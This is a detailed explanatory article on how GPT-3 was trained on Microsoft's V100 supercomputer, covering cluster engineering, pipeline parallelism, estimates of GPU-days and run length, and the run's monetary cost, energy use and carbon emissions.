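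OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) mostly describes technical failures. The team's largest Kubernetes cluster was then in Azure, and others ran on physical hardware. At 500 nodes, researchers' commands began to time out. The cause was etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores the cluster's state. Its disk could handle 5,000 operations per second, but it was attached over a network, so each write took 2 milliseconds. Because etcd writes one item at a time, it could manage only about 500 writes per second. Moving etcd to a disk inside the machine cut the delay to 0.2 milliseconds and solved the problem.

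After the cluster grew past 1,000 nodes, its database reached the default size limit of 2 GB and stopped accepting writes. Every node then failed its health check, and the program that automatically adds and removes nodes selected all the workers for shutdown. The engineers raised the limit and stopped the program from acting if it was about to remove more than half the cluster.

The network was a bigger obstacle to training across many servers. Machines could exchange 10 to 15 gigabits per second directly, but pods using Kubernetes's networking add-on got only about 2. OpenAI's largest jobs at this point ran without Kubernetes, on virtual machines that the researchers managed themselves. Each GPU server in the 2020 supercomputer had 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, roughly 30 times that of the earlier direct connections.

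By January 2021, OpenAI's largest jobs ran on Kubernetes. *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes the infrastructure used for GPT-3, for the image models CLIP and DALL-E, and for smaller experiments such as Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling laws. It doesn't name the Microsoft supercomputer. The 7,500 nodes can't all have been servers with eight V100s, because that would make 60,000 GPUs, so many were presumably CPU-only machines.

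A large job usually took up whole nodes, with one pod on each, so its GPUs could use NVLink within a node and exchange data directly with the network card without competing with other programs. The clusters also had full bisection bandwidth, meaning that half the nodes could send data to the other half at the same time, each at its full network speed, so it didn't matter which nodes a job got.

Starting a job was harder than placing it. A training run can't begin until all its pods are ready, but Kubernetes starts pods one by one. If two experiments each need the entire cluster, Kubernetes may start half the pods of each, leaving both experiments waiting forever for the rest. OpenAI's engineers eventually settled on an add-on that starts either all of a job's pods or none. Another program reserved nodes for each research team but let low-priority jobs borrow them when they were idle.

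All the pods in a large job communicate as one group, and if any of them fails, the whole job stops. The job therefore saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, at regular intervals and restarts from the latest one. Larger jobs lose more time to failures. Suppose, for illustration, that each server fails once a year and a job saves a checkpoint every hour, so that a failure loses half an hour of work on average. A job on 125 servers would fail about every three days and lose less than 1% of its time. A job on all 1,250 servers would fail about every seven hours and lose about 7%, plus the time it takes to restart.

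The hardware-time method overstates the amount of useful training when GPU-days are calculated from a run's start and end dates. Those GPU-days include lost work and restarts, but the speed in TFLOPS they are multiplied by usually comes from steps that went well.

OpenAI tried to catch faulty hardware before it stopped a job. Some checks ran constantly on every node to detect bad disks, network problems and GPU errors, such as uncorrectable memory errors. If a node failed a check, the software stopped giving it new work. Resetting the GPU or the server often fixed the problem, but sometimes a technician had to replace the GPU. Some faults don't produce an error code, so the engineers also wrote tests that took full control of a GPU for a few seconds or minutes. Every new node had to pass these tests before taking on normal work, and the software repeated them from time to time on idle nodes.

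### Where it was, and how long it lasted

In 2020, Microsoft refused to say where the machine was. It is easy to confuse with a later machine in Iowa, which the company disclosed in 2023. Microsoft connects its later systems with GPT-4, and Lockwood lists the Iowa machine separately, under 2022 and 2023. Neither gives any reason to think that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in Iowa.

The V100 machine was OpenAI's newest supercomputer for only about two years. Scott said in 2024 that Microsoft delivered the next one, for GPT-4, in 2022. He compared the first machine to a shark and the second to an orca, and Microsoft has disclosed nothing more about the difference in size.

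Lockwood's list has no date for when Microsoft switched off the V100s, but how long it kept the A100s that succeeded them gives a rough idea. In October 2026, 2,400 servers holding 19,200 A100s appeared on eBay. Lockwood identified them as Microsoft's from a network card that only Azure uses, and thinks they may have come from the Iowa machine. If so, Microsoft kept them for roughly three to five years. V100s installed around the end of 2019 and kept for as long would have been gone by about the end of 2024, though Microsoft may have kept some longer for lighter work.

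## How GPT-3 was trained on V100s, 2020

OpenAI has never published how many GPUs trained GPT-3 or how many days the run took. Brown and colleagues report that they trained every size of the model on V100s, on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". They also give the number of operations, and OpenAI later told researchers at Google how fast the GPUs ran, so the total GPU time is fairly well known. The widely quoted "10,000 GPUs for 14.8 days" is much less reliable, because neither number came from OpenAI.

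### The model and the training schedule

GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, and it represents every token by 12,288 values. Its design is otherwise close to GPT-2's.

Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered 45 TB of compressed text down to 570 GB, then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a larger version of the web text used to train GPT-2. The collection held about 500 billion tokens, but training stopped after 300 billion. OpenAI also sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

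The first batches held about 32,000 tokens, or 16 sequences of 2,048. The batch size then grew steadily over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 sequences. OpenAI chose the full batch size by measuring how noisy the gradients were during training. At 3.2 million tokens per step, 300 billion tokens take about 94,000 steps. Nvidia's Megatron-LM run had 300,000 steps, but its batches were a sixth of the size.

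### At least 88 GPUs for one copy

Mixed-precision training with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter, so GPT-3's weights, gradients and optimizer states come to

175 × 10^9 × 16 bytes = 2.8 TB.

That would fill 88 V100s of 32 GB each, leaving almost no room for activations. It would fill 175 of the 16 GB version, and Brown and colleagues don't say which version they used.

OpenAI may have needed less memory than this. The paper's list of contributions credits Prafulla Dhariwal with memory optimizations for "fully half-precision training". If that means OpenAI stored everything in FP16, including Adam's averages, with no FP32 master copy, each parameter would take 8 bytes and one copy of the model would fit on 44 GPUs. The paper doesn't explain the method, or how OpenAI kept small updates from being lost to rounding.

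One copy of GPT-3 was too big for a single server, so Brown and colleagues split the model both within each matrix multiplication and across the layers. *Techniques for training large neural networks*, a later OpenAI overview, calls these methods tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism. Brown and colleagues also chose the number of layers and their width partly so that the work would divide evenly among the GPUs. They had this freedom because earlier experiments had found that a model's exact shape hardly affects its loss.

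OpenAI has not published how many GPUs shared each layer or how many groups of layers there were. The usual rule, from Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues' *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), is to split each layer across the GPUs of one server, then use pipeline parallelism between servers. When they tested a model of about 162 billion parameters on 64 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs, training was fastest with each layer split across all the GPUs of one server. OpenAI said it aimed to minimize data transfer between servers, which suggests a similar arrangement.

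If eight V100s shared each layer and 16 such groups held six layers each, one copy of GPT-3 would span 128 GPUs, with about 22 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer states on each. The calculations below use this assumed layout. OpenAI's can't have been very different if the company used 32 GB chips and the 16-byte method.

### How pipeline parallelism works

Each group of layers in a pipeline is called a stage. If the whole batch goes through in one piece, only one stage works at a time. With N stages, each GPU is therefore idle for 1 − 1/N of the time, as *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains. For 16 stages that is 94%.

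The remedy is to cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. Suppose there are four stages with one GPU each, and four microbatches. In the forward pass, the GPUs work on these microbatches:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle | idle | idle |
| GPU 2 | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle | idle |
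| GPU 3 | idle | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle |
| GPU 4 | idle | idle | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each GPU works in four of the seven slots and waits in the other three, so it is idle 43% of the time. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. With K stages and M microbatches, the idle share is

(K − 1) / (M + K − 1).

Engineers call this idle time the bubble. Sixteen microbatches instead of four would cut it from 43% to 16%. (Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the working time instead, which gives (K − 1)/M, or 75% for the schedule in the table. Bubble percentages from different papers aren't always comparable.)

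The next batch can't fill the gap because it needs the updated weights, and the optimizer can't update them until it has the gradients from every microbatch.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, tested the method on Google's TPUs. With 32 microbatches, going from two stages to eight made a language model train 3.5 times as fast, against an ideal of four. With the batch left whole, the speedup was only 1.3 times. They found the bubble almost negligible once there were at least four times as many microbatches as stages. At that ratio the formula still gives an idle share of up to 20%, but GPUs can spend some of that time recomputing activations.

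Pipelines suit slow networks because their stages exchange little data. For one sequence, each GPT-3 stage passes 2,048 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or 50 MB, of activations to the next and receives gradients of the same size back. With tensor parallelism in the assumed layout, each GPU sends about 2.1 GB for the same sequence and the same six layers, even without recomputation. This is 21 times the combined size of the activations and gradients, so tensor parallelism is better suited to NVLink. Huang and colleagues tested their pipeline on GPUs without NVLink, and going from two to eight stages still made training 3.3 times as fast.

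### The operation count

Operation counting gives GPT-3's total directly:

6 × 174.6 × 10^9 parameters × 300 × 10^9 tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

Dividing the total by 8.64 × 10^19, the number of operations in one petaflop/s-day, gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days. This is about 40 times the operations needed for the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM run and 20 times the estimate for Turing-NLG. The figure was calculated, not measured, but its two inputs are well documented and it doesn't depend on the hardware.

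OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on 300 billion tokens each, to test whether performance improved smoothly with size:

| Parameters | Layers | Full batch, in tokens | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 0.5 million | 2.6 |
| 356 million | 24 | 0.5 million | 7.4 |
| 760 million | 24 | 0.5 million | 15.8 |
| 1.32 billion | 24 | 1 million | 27.5 |
| 2.65 billion | 32 | 1 million | 55.2 |
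| 6.66 billion | 32 | 2 million | 139 |
| 12.85 billion | 40 | 2 million | 268 |
| 174.6 billion | 96 | 3.2 million | 3,640 |

Training the seven smaller models took about 516 petaflop/s-days in total, 14% of what the largest one took. The 13-billion-parameter model used over half of those 516. Neither total includes test runs or failed attempts, which Brown and colleagues don't report.

### The speed of the GPUs

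Each V100 ran at 24.6 TFLOPS while training GPT-3, which is 19.7% of the chip's 125 TFLOPS peak. This is the only published speed for the run. It comes from Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, who used it to estimate GPT-3's energy use. They credit the figure to a February 2021 personal communication from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They compared GPT-3 with four large Google models, which ran on TPU v3 chips at 28% to 39% of peak.

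It's unclear whether GPT-3 ran more or less efficiently than Megatron-LM. Nvidia reported that Megatron-LM's GPUs reached 29.5 TFLOPS each, or 23% of their peak, but this almost certainly includes the operations that GPUs repeat to recompute activations. Without those, the figure drops to about 22 TFLOPS. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 is 24.6 TFLOPS, and it may or may not include the repeated operations. GPT-3 ran slightly faster than Megatron-LM if it doesn't, but slower, at a useful speed of about 18.5 TFLOPS, if it does.

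V100s could reach higher throughput than this. Microsoft reported 41.4 TFLOPS for Turing-NLG, and according to Narayanan and colleagues, DeepSpeed later ran a trillion-parameter model on V100s at 36% of peak. OpenAI hasn't explained the gap, so what follows is conjecture.

Combining gradients over the network probably did not slow training much. In the assumed layout, each GPU holds 1.4 billion parameters and sends about 5.5 GB of gradients per step. With eight GPUs per server, each GPU's share of the network bandwidth is 6.25 GB/s, so the exchange takes about 0.9 seconds. A full step needs 3.35 × 10^18 FLOP, which takes 136 seconds on 1,000 GPUs at the reported speed and 13.6 seconds on 10,000. Even on 10,000 GPUs, the exchange would take less than 7% of the step.

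The small early batches can't explain much either. A batch of 16 sequences is far too small to keep thousands of GPUs busy, but the batch reached full size within the first 12 billion tokens, or 4% of the run.

The software may have mattered more. Narayanan and colleagues ran a model of GPT-3's size on A100s and raised the speed from 113 to 135 TFLOPS just by merging small operations, as DeepSpeed had done for BERT. They also found that combining tensor and pipeline parallelism badly could halve the speed. OpenAI had its own specialist in fast GPU code, Scott Gray, so it may already have merged many of these operations, but it was working at this scale before anyone had published such tests.

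The pipeline bubble is the most interesting possibility, because its size depends on how many GPUs OpenAI used. More GPUs mean more copies of the model, and so fewer sequences for each copy's pipeline. With 1,000 GPUs in the assumed layout, each of about eight copies would get some 190 sequences per step, and the GPUs would be idle 7% of the time. With 10,000, each of 78 copies would get only about 20 sequences, and the GPUs would be idle 43% of the time. To average 24.6 TFLOPS, they would then have had to run at 43 TFLOPS while working. That isn't impossible, but it is slightly above Turing-NLG's speed, which is some evidence that OpenAI used fewer than 10,000 GPUs.

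### 405 GPU-years

Dividing the operations by the speed gives the GPU time:

3.14 × 10^23 / (24.6 × 10^12 × 86,400) ≈ 147,700 GPU-days,

or 405 GPU-years. That is about 31 times what Nvidia spent on its largest Megatron-LM model. If the 24.6 TFLOPS includes recomputed operations, the total rises by a third, to about 197,000 GPU-days.

Two other estimates are lower. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, gives 355 years on one V100, assuming a speed of 28 TFLOPS. Narayanan and colleagues give 288 years, which implies about 35 TFLOPS for the same operation count. NVIDIA expresses the 288-year estimate as 36 years on eight V100s or seven months on 512. All three totals assume essentially the same amount of work but different speeds, and only the 405-year estimate uses a speed that OpenAI reported for its own run.

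Narayanan and colleagues also calculate that training GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s. This projection is for Nvidia's software on a newer chip, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI's run took.

### Where the 14.8 days come from

The energy comparison by Patterson and colleagues has a row for the number of chips and another for the training time. For Google's models they had exact figures. For GPT-3 they had the number of operations and the speed per GPU, which fix the product of chips and days but neither one separately. They explain in an appendix that it makes no difference to their carbon estimate whether OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs for two weeks or 1,000 for twenty, but that they needed one number for the table. They took 10,000 from an Nvidia press release and divided:

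147,700 GPU-days / 10,000 GPUs ≈ 14.8 days.

The press release was probably NVIDIA's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*. It quotes OpenAI's sentence about using part of a cluster, and a few paragraphs later it mentions the 10,000-GPU supercomputer that Microsoft had just announced. It never states that GPT-3 used all 10,000 GPUs, and Patterson and colleagues wrote only that the release "suggests" this. Readers who take both numbers from the table and skip the appendix can easily mistake the 14.8 days for a measurement.

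Narayanan and colleagues also write, without giving a source, that training GPT-3 took roughly 10,000 GPUs. Some of them worked at Nvidia or Microsoft and may have had inside information, but they may equally have repeated the total number of GPUs in the cluster. Their number conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it used part of the cluster, unless they rounded up a lot.

### How long the run probably took

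The duration depends on the number of GPUs:

| V100s | Days at 24.6 TFLOPS | Days if that speed includes recomputation | Idle share from the pipeline bubble* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148 | 197 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 29.5 | 39 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 43% |

*This loss is for the assumed layout of 16 stages with eight GPUs each, with one sequence per microbatch and a full batch. The reported speed should already include it.

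The dates suggest that the run used more than 1,000 GPUs. GeekWire's trial report dates Microsoft's machine to about January 2020, and the GPT-3 paper came out in late May. Patterson and colleagues list 2020 as the year the model ran, without giving a month. A run on 1,000 GPUs that started on 1 January would have finished on about 28 May, leaving no time for the work OpenAI did before publishing. It tested the model on dozens of benchmarks, recruited several hundred people to see whether they could tell its news articles from real ones, and checked its training data for test questions.

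If those jobs took two months, training took at most about three months, which would require at least 1,600 GPUs. OpenAI wrote that it used "part of" the cluster, which had 10,000 GPUs, so it used fewer than 10,000. The final run therefore probably took between two weeks and three months. It may have started earlier, since one Microsoft executive dates the machine to 2019, in which case it could have run longer on fewer GPUs. Time lost to failures and restarts would lengthen any of these estimates.

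### The bug that OpenAI left in

Web text used to train a model may include questions from the benchmarks used to test it, and sometimes the answers. OpenAI tried to remove this overlap before training GPT-3. Its program searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both a benchmark and the training text, then deleted those words from the training text, along with 200 characters on either side. It discarded any document that these deletions split into more than ten pieces.

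Brown and colleagues later checked how much overlap remained and found that a bug had caused the filter to fail on long documents such as books. They decided against retraining because of the cost. A corrected run would have taken roughly another 147,700 GPU-days on a cluster that OpenAI also needed for other work.

Because of the bug, several language-modelling benchmarks and the Children's Book Test, which asks for missing words in children's stories, overlapped almost completely with the training text, so OpenAI left them out. For the remaining tests, it compared the overall score with the score on "clean" examples, which had no overlap. On LAMBADA, 43% of the examples overlapped, but accuracy was 86.0% on the clean ones and 86.4% overall. The gap was larger on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where GPT-3 scored 79.3% on the clean questions and 82.3% overall. Overlap may have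 inflated that result, but the clean questions may also have been harder.

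## What the GPT-3 run cost in money and electricity, estimates from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI has never published what it paid to train GPT-3. Outsiders estimate it, mostly by multiplying the hours the GPUs ran by the hourly cost of one GPU. The hours are fairly well known. At the speed OpenAI reported, the run took 147,700 GPU-days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. The hourly cost is less certain, because it can mean either a rental price or the value a GPU loses through use. Estimates therefore range from under $2 million to $12 million.

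### Renting the GPUs

On 3 June 2020, days after the GPT-3 paper came out, Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, posted an overview of the model. In it, Li put the cost of a single training run at $4.6 million. The calculation was

355 GPU-years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.66 million.

The 355-year estimate depends on a speed of 28 TFLOPS, which nobody had measured. Li doubled the V100's theoretical single-precision speed of 14 TFLOPS to account for half precision. Li left out the tensor cores, listed in the estimate at 112 TFLOPS, because in practice mixed precision made image models less than twice as fast and language models at most four times as fast. Partly by luck, the guess was only 14% above the 24.6 TFLOPS that OpenAI later reported.

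The $1.50 was Lambda's own price. Li described it as the lowest rate available for a three-year commitment, and Lambda charged $12 an hour for a server with eight V100s. It was probably a low price for GPU time in 2020, and it may not cover the fast network GPT-3 needed between servers.

Keeping Li's price but using OpenAI's speed gives

3.55 million GPU-hours × $1.50 ≈ $5.3 million.

The large cloud companies' list prices were roughly twice as high. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run comes to $10.6 million. If the 24.6 TFLOPS includes operations that the GPUs repeated to save memory, these costs rise by a third, to $7.1 million at Lambda's price and $14.2 million at $3.

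OpenAI may have paid much less than list price. Microsoft was both its investor and its supplier, and had agreed in 2016 to provide it with about $50 million of computing at far below the usual price. The rental estimates therefore better reflect what an outsider would have paid to repeat the run than what OpenAI paid.

### The $12 million and $49 million estimates

Ben Cottier made a higher estimate in 2022, while studying how quickly other groups could reproduce GPT-3. He estimated that the final run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. His total including experiments and failed attempts was $49 million, with an interval of $15 million to $130 million.

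His model for the final run was

cost = operations × rental price per operation at peak speed × discount factor / utilization.

At its peak of 125 TFLOPS, a V100 would need about 698,000 hours to do GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Dividing by a utilization of 19.7% gives 3.55 million hours again, because this is Li's calculation in a different order. Cottier's version adds a discount factor. Cottier used 0.63 for a one-year commitment on Google's cloud, and assumed that a company with its own hardware pays 0.3 times the on-demand price.

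The $12 million doesn't seem to include either discount. It comes to about $3.40 an hour over 3.55 million hours, slightly more than a typical list price. If Cottier had applied the owners' discount to that many hours, the list price would have had to be over $11 an hour.

The interval of $5 million to $33 million is less specific to GPT-3 than it looks. Cottier's intervals for training costs generally ran from 0.4 to 2.7 times the central estimate, which gives almost exactly this range for a central estimate of $12 million.

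To include experiments, Cottier multiplied the final run's cost by 3, with an interval of 2 to 5. He based this partly on a researcher at an AI company, who told him that preliminary work almost certainly took at least as much computing as the final run. The same researcher wouldn't have been shocked by ten times as much for a team learning from scratch. Cottier took 2 as his lower limit and put the upper limit about halfway from there to 10 on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, EleutherAI, a research collective that Connor Leahy co-founded after trying to repeat GPT-2, used only a third of its computing on preliminary work for a 20-billion-parameter model. But one of the project's main contributors told Cottier that the team already had experience with similar models and had probably been a bit lucky.

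Three times $12 million is $36 million, well short of $49 million, probably because the higher figure is a mean. Both intervals extend further above the central value than below it, which raises the averages. If both quantities follow lognormal distributions, the usual choice for intervals of this shape, the mean cost of the final run is about $15 million and the mean multiplier is about 3.3, which gives a product just under $50 million. The median would be nearer $40 million, which is a better match for the $12 million.

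### What the run used up

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge each training run for the value its hardware lost during the run, which they call the amortized cost. A company that buys GPUs still has them when training ends, so charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate its cost. The GPUs lose value because newer chips do more work for the same money.

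They assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which GPUs improve in performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. After a year, a GPU is worth 10^-0.14, or 72%, of what it was worth before. The method has three steps, and the published inputs make it possible to follow them for GPT-3:

1. Find the purchase cost. A 32 GB V100 cost $11,458 in May 2018. Multiplying by 1.69 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $23,800 per GPU.
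2. Work out what that hardware was worth when training began. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs reach their buyers 90 days after going on sale, and that a team needs 60 days after training to test the model and write the paper. For GPT-3 that leaves about 1.7 years in between, so the value had fallen to 23,800 × 10^(-0.14 × 1.7), or $13,800.
3. Calculate the loss during training with the formula

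amortized cost ≈ value per GPU at the start × GPU-years × 0.14 × ln 10.

The factor ln 10 converts a rate in powers of ten into an ordinary rate of decline, about 32% a year. (It compounds to the 28% loss per year in the example above.) For GPT-3 the result is

$13,800 × 405 × 0.322 ≈ $1.8 million.

Cottier and colleagues report a hardware cost of $4 million for all of GPT-3's development. Multiplying the recalculated $1.8 million for the final run by 2.2, their median multiplier for experiments, also gives $4.0 million, so the recalculation seems right.

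This method needs only the total GPU-hours, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI never published how many GPUs it used. The result also doesn't depend much on how depreciation is calculated. Spreading the purchase cost evenly over four years, about as long as Microsoft seems to have kept its next generation of GPUs, would give $2.4 million.

Cottier's 2022 estimate for the final run was almost seven times the amortized figure. The gap comes from the cost per GPU-hour, about $3.40 in the earlier estimate and about 51 cents in the later one, rather than from a change in the size of the run. A cloud company's rental price also has to cover the building, electricity, maintenance, staff, idle time and profit, none of which are included in the amortized hardware cost. Idle time matters even for a company with its own cluster, because GPUs lose value whether or not anyone is using them, and the amortized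 figure includes only the hours the model used.

Two models of about GPT-3's size provide a check on these estimates, because their actual costs are partly known. Meta trained OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, for 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million from cloud prices and $700,000 by amortizing the hardware. For BLOOM, trained by an open research collaboration, they infer that the final run actually cost about $1.2 million, which is between their cloud estimate of $2 million and an amortized estimate of $800,000 to $900,000. The amortized estimate was too low for both models. Cottier and colleagues consider such estimates accurate to between 0.3 and 4 times the stated value, which gives a range of about $0.5 million to $7 million for GPT-3.

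### Cloud prices, purchase and staff

Cottier and colleagues also calculate costs from cloud prices, as Li did. For each model, they use prices from the cloud its developer probably used, which for OpenAI is Microsoft's Azure. They normally take the price for a three-year commitment, because they requested quotes and found that large customers can pay well below list price. Across all their models, the cloud costs were on average twice the amortized ones. If GPT-3 were typical, its cloud cost would be a little under $4 million, somewhat below the cost at Lambda's price and OpenAI's speed.

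Only the cost of buying the hardware depends on the number of GPUs. At $23,800 each, the 10,000 V100s in Microsoft's supercomputer would have cost $238 million, but OpenAI used only part of the machine. Buying 1,600 V100s, about the fewest that would have finished the run in three months, would have cost $38 million. Cottier and colleagues consider purchase estimates accurate to within a factor of two, but the estimate for GPT-3 is less certain because the number of GPUs to count is unknown.

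Staff pay is harder to pin down. Cottier and colleagues count 25 contributors to GPT-3 and assume that each spent between 5% and 80% of their time on it, with a median of 20%. They put a typical contributor's annual pay, including shares in the company and overheads, at $330,000. Multiplying the medians gives

25 × 0.2 × $330,000 ≈ $1.7 million

for each year of work. The pay data came largely from Google and from industry averages, and Cottier and colleagues warn that it may be especially unreliable for OpenAI's early years, when it was unclear what a stake in the company was worth.

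For the four models studied this way, staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost and hardware made up 47% to 64%. At those shares, with hardware at $4 million, GPT-3's whole development would have cost roughly $6 million to $8.5 million, including $2 million to $4 million for staff.

| Kind of cost | GPT-3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rental, final run | $5.3 million to $10.6 million | What would an outsider have paid to repeat the run in 2020? |
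| Amortized hardware, final run | $1.8 million | How much value did the GPUs lose during the run? |
| Hardware purchase | $38 million to $238 million | How much money did someone need before training could start? |
| Amortized hardware, energy and staff, all development | $6 million to $8.5 million | What did it take to create the model, for a company with its own GPUs? |

Buying the cluster would have cost many times more than renting it to train GPT-3. The rental price is relevant to whether a university could have trained the model, and the purchase price to how many companies could have built the cluster. Headlines that give a single "cost of GPT-3" usually cover only the final run, and often don't mention whether the figure is for renting or owning the hardware.

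### The 1,287 megawatt-hours

The estimate of GPT-3's electricity use is on firmer ground, because OpenAI supplied most of the inputs. Patterson and colleagues multiply the GPU-hours by the average power per GPU, then by the power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is a data centre's total electricity divided by what its computers use, so it adds the cost of cooling and of delivering the power:

3.55 million hours × 330 watts × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 megawatt-hours.

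OpenAI measured the 330 watts while GPT-3 was running and also supplied the data centre's PUE of 1.10, which is efficient. At the 2020 US average of 1.59, the total would have been about 1,860 megawatt-hours.

The 330-watt figure is above the 300-watt rated maximum of the usual type of V100, but according to Patterson and colleagues, their power figures also include each chip's share of the server's memory, fans, main processors and network interface. Their only other V100 measurement, for a small translation model, must have been about 320 watts, since the two average 325.

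Estimates made without measurements can be far off. Patterson and colleagues also found that Strubell's team had overestimated the emissions from Google's automated search for a better model design by a factor of 88. Strubell's team had assumed an average data centre and full-size models, but Google had used small models in the search to save time.

The GPT-3 energy figure could be too low. If the reported speed includes repeated operations, the energy rises by a third, to about 1,700 megawatt-hours. The calculation starts from the operations the model needed, so it leaves out any work that OpenAI lost to hardware failures. It also covers only the servers that held the GPUs, not the CPU-only machines in OpenAI's clusters.

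At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run's 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity cost $90,000, about 5% of the amortized hardware cost. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that the run's energy use equaled about 0.012% of Microsoft's in 2020.

Low utilization increased the run's electricity use, because a GPU draws power even while it waits for data. By their ratings, a V100 should do 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Google's TPU v3, but in the measurements that Patterson and colleagues collected for large language models, the TPU v3 did twice as much per watt as the V100. If OpenAI's V100s had run at the 41.4 TFLOPS that Microsoft reported for Turing-NLG, and drawn the same 330 watts, GPT-3 would have needed only about 765 megawatt-hours. The power would probably have risen somewhat with the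 speed, so the real saving would have been smaller.

### The 552 tonnes

Turning energy into emissions requires one more number, the carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour. Patterson and colleagues used 0.429 kg, the US average:

1,287 megawatt-hours × 0.429 tonnes per megawatt-hour ≈ 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

CO2 equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, converted according to their warming effect. The total is about what a passenger jet emits in three round trips between San Francisco and New York.

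The average is a stand-in, because Microsoft has never said where the machine was, and emissions depend heavily on location. The same run would have emitted about 700 tonnes at the 0.545 kg per kilowatt-hour that Patterson and colleagues give for a Google data centre in Taiwan in 2019, and 113 tonnes at the 0.088 kg they later reported for one in Oklahoma. The 552 tonnes could easily be wrong by a factor of several even if the energy figure is right.

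These caveats soon disappeared, even from the same group's work. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues had made clear that the US average energy mix and the 10,000 GPUs were assumptions. In their 2022 article, they stated both as fact, writing that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s and that the energy mix "matched the U.S. data center average".

The 2022 article compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a Google language model that scored higher on tests. Training GLaM took 456 megawatt-hours and emitted 40 tonnes, while GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much energy and emitted about 14 times as much. The energy comparison is based largely on measurements. But a factor of about five in the emissions arises because the article uses the electricity supply at Google's actual site in Oklahoma for GLaM and an assumed average for GPT-3. If Microsoft's machine ran on equally clean electricity, GPT-3's emissions were also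 only 2.8 times GLaM's.

None of these figures include manufacturing the chips, and data on that are poor because GPU makers don't publish them. In a more recent study of other models, the assumed figure for Nvidia's H100, a much newer chip, is 0.013 kg of CO2 equivalent per GPU-hour. If the V100 were similar, manufacturing would add about 46 tonnes, or 8%.

### Experiments before the final run

Teams test their plans on smaller models before starting a run of several million GPU-hours, and the large run itself sometimes fails. OpenAI has published no account of such tests or failures for GPT-3, apart from the seven smaller models in the paper, which together took 14% as much computing as the largest.

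Cottier and colleagues therefore relied on other projects for their multiplier. Meta's OPT team estimated that its total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, about 63% of the computing went into smaller models, which makes the total 2.7 times the final run. Cottier and colleagues chose a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The low end is only just above what the seven smaller GPT-3 models require, so it would mean that OpenAI ran almost no other experiments.

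The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full, has since released more detailed records. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the impact of developing a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. In their abstract, they put development at about 50% of the impact of training, which would make the total 1.5 times that of the final runs. Some of the same researchers restated this result in a later paper as about 50% of total computing, which would make the total twice that of the final runs. The two statements can't both be right as written, but both multiples are within Cottier and colleagues' interval.

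The later paper found a much higher share. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, accounted for the work on Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours on H100s. Development took another 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total, so the whole project used 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. (This excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which generated training data.)

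Multiplying GPT-3's figures by 5.6 would be a mistake, because the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper had only pretraining, the long initial training on a large body of text, while most of Olmo 3's stages came afterwards. In those later stages, researchers taught the models to follow instructions and to reason through problems. They tried many versions of each stage, and development took over 91% of the GPU-hours in each. For pretraining, Morrison and colleagues found that development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours, which makes the total 3.2 times the final run. That is within Cottier and colleagues' range, though towards the top.

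Company accounts suggest larger ratios. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, drew on new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took 10% to 23% of research computing at three companies. That implies total research computing of 4 to 10 times the final runs, but this includes all of a company's research, even on models it never released.

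These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments usually run at lower utilization than a final run, so they perform fewer operations per dollar and account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Morrison and colleagues conclude the opposite, that counting operations would widen the gap.

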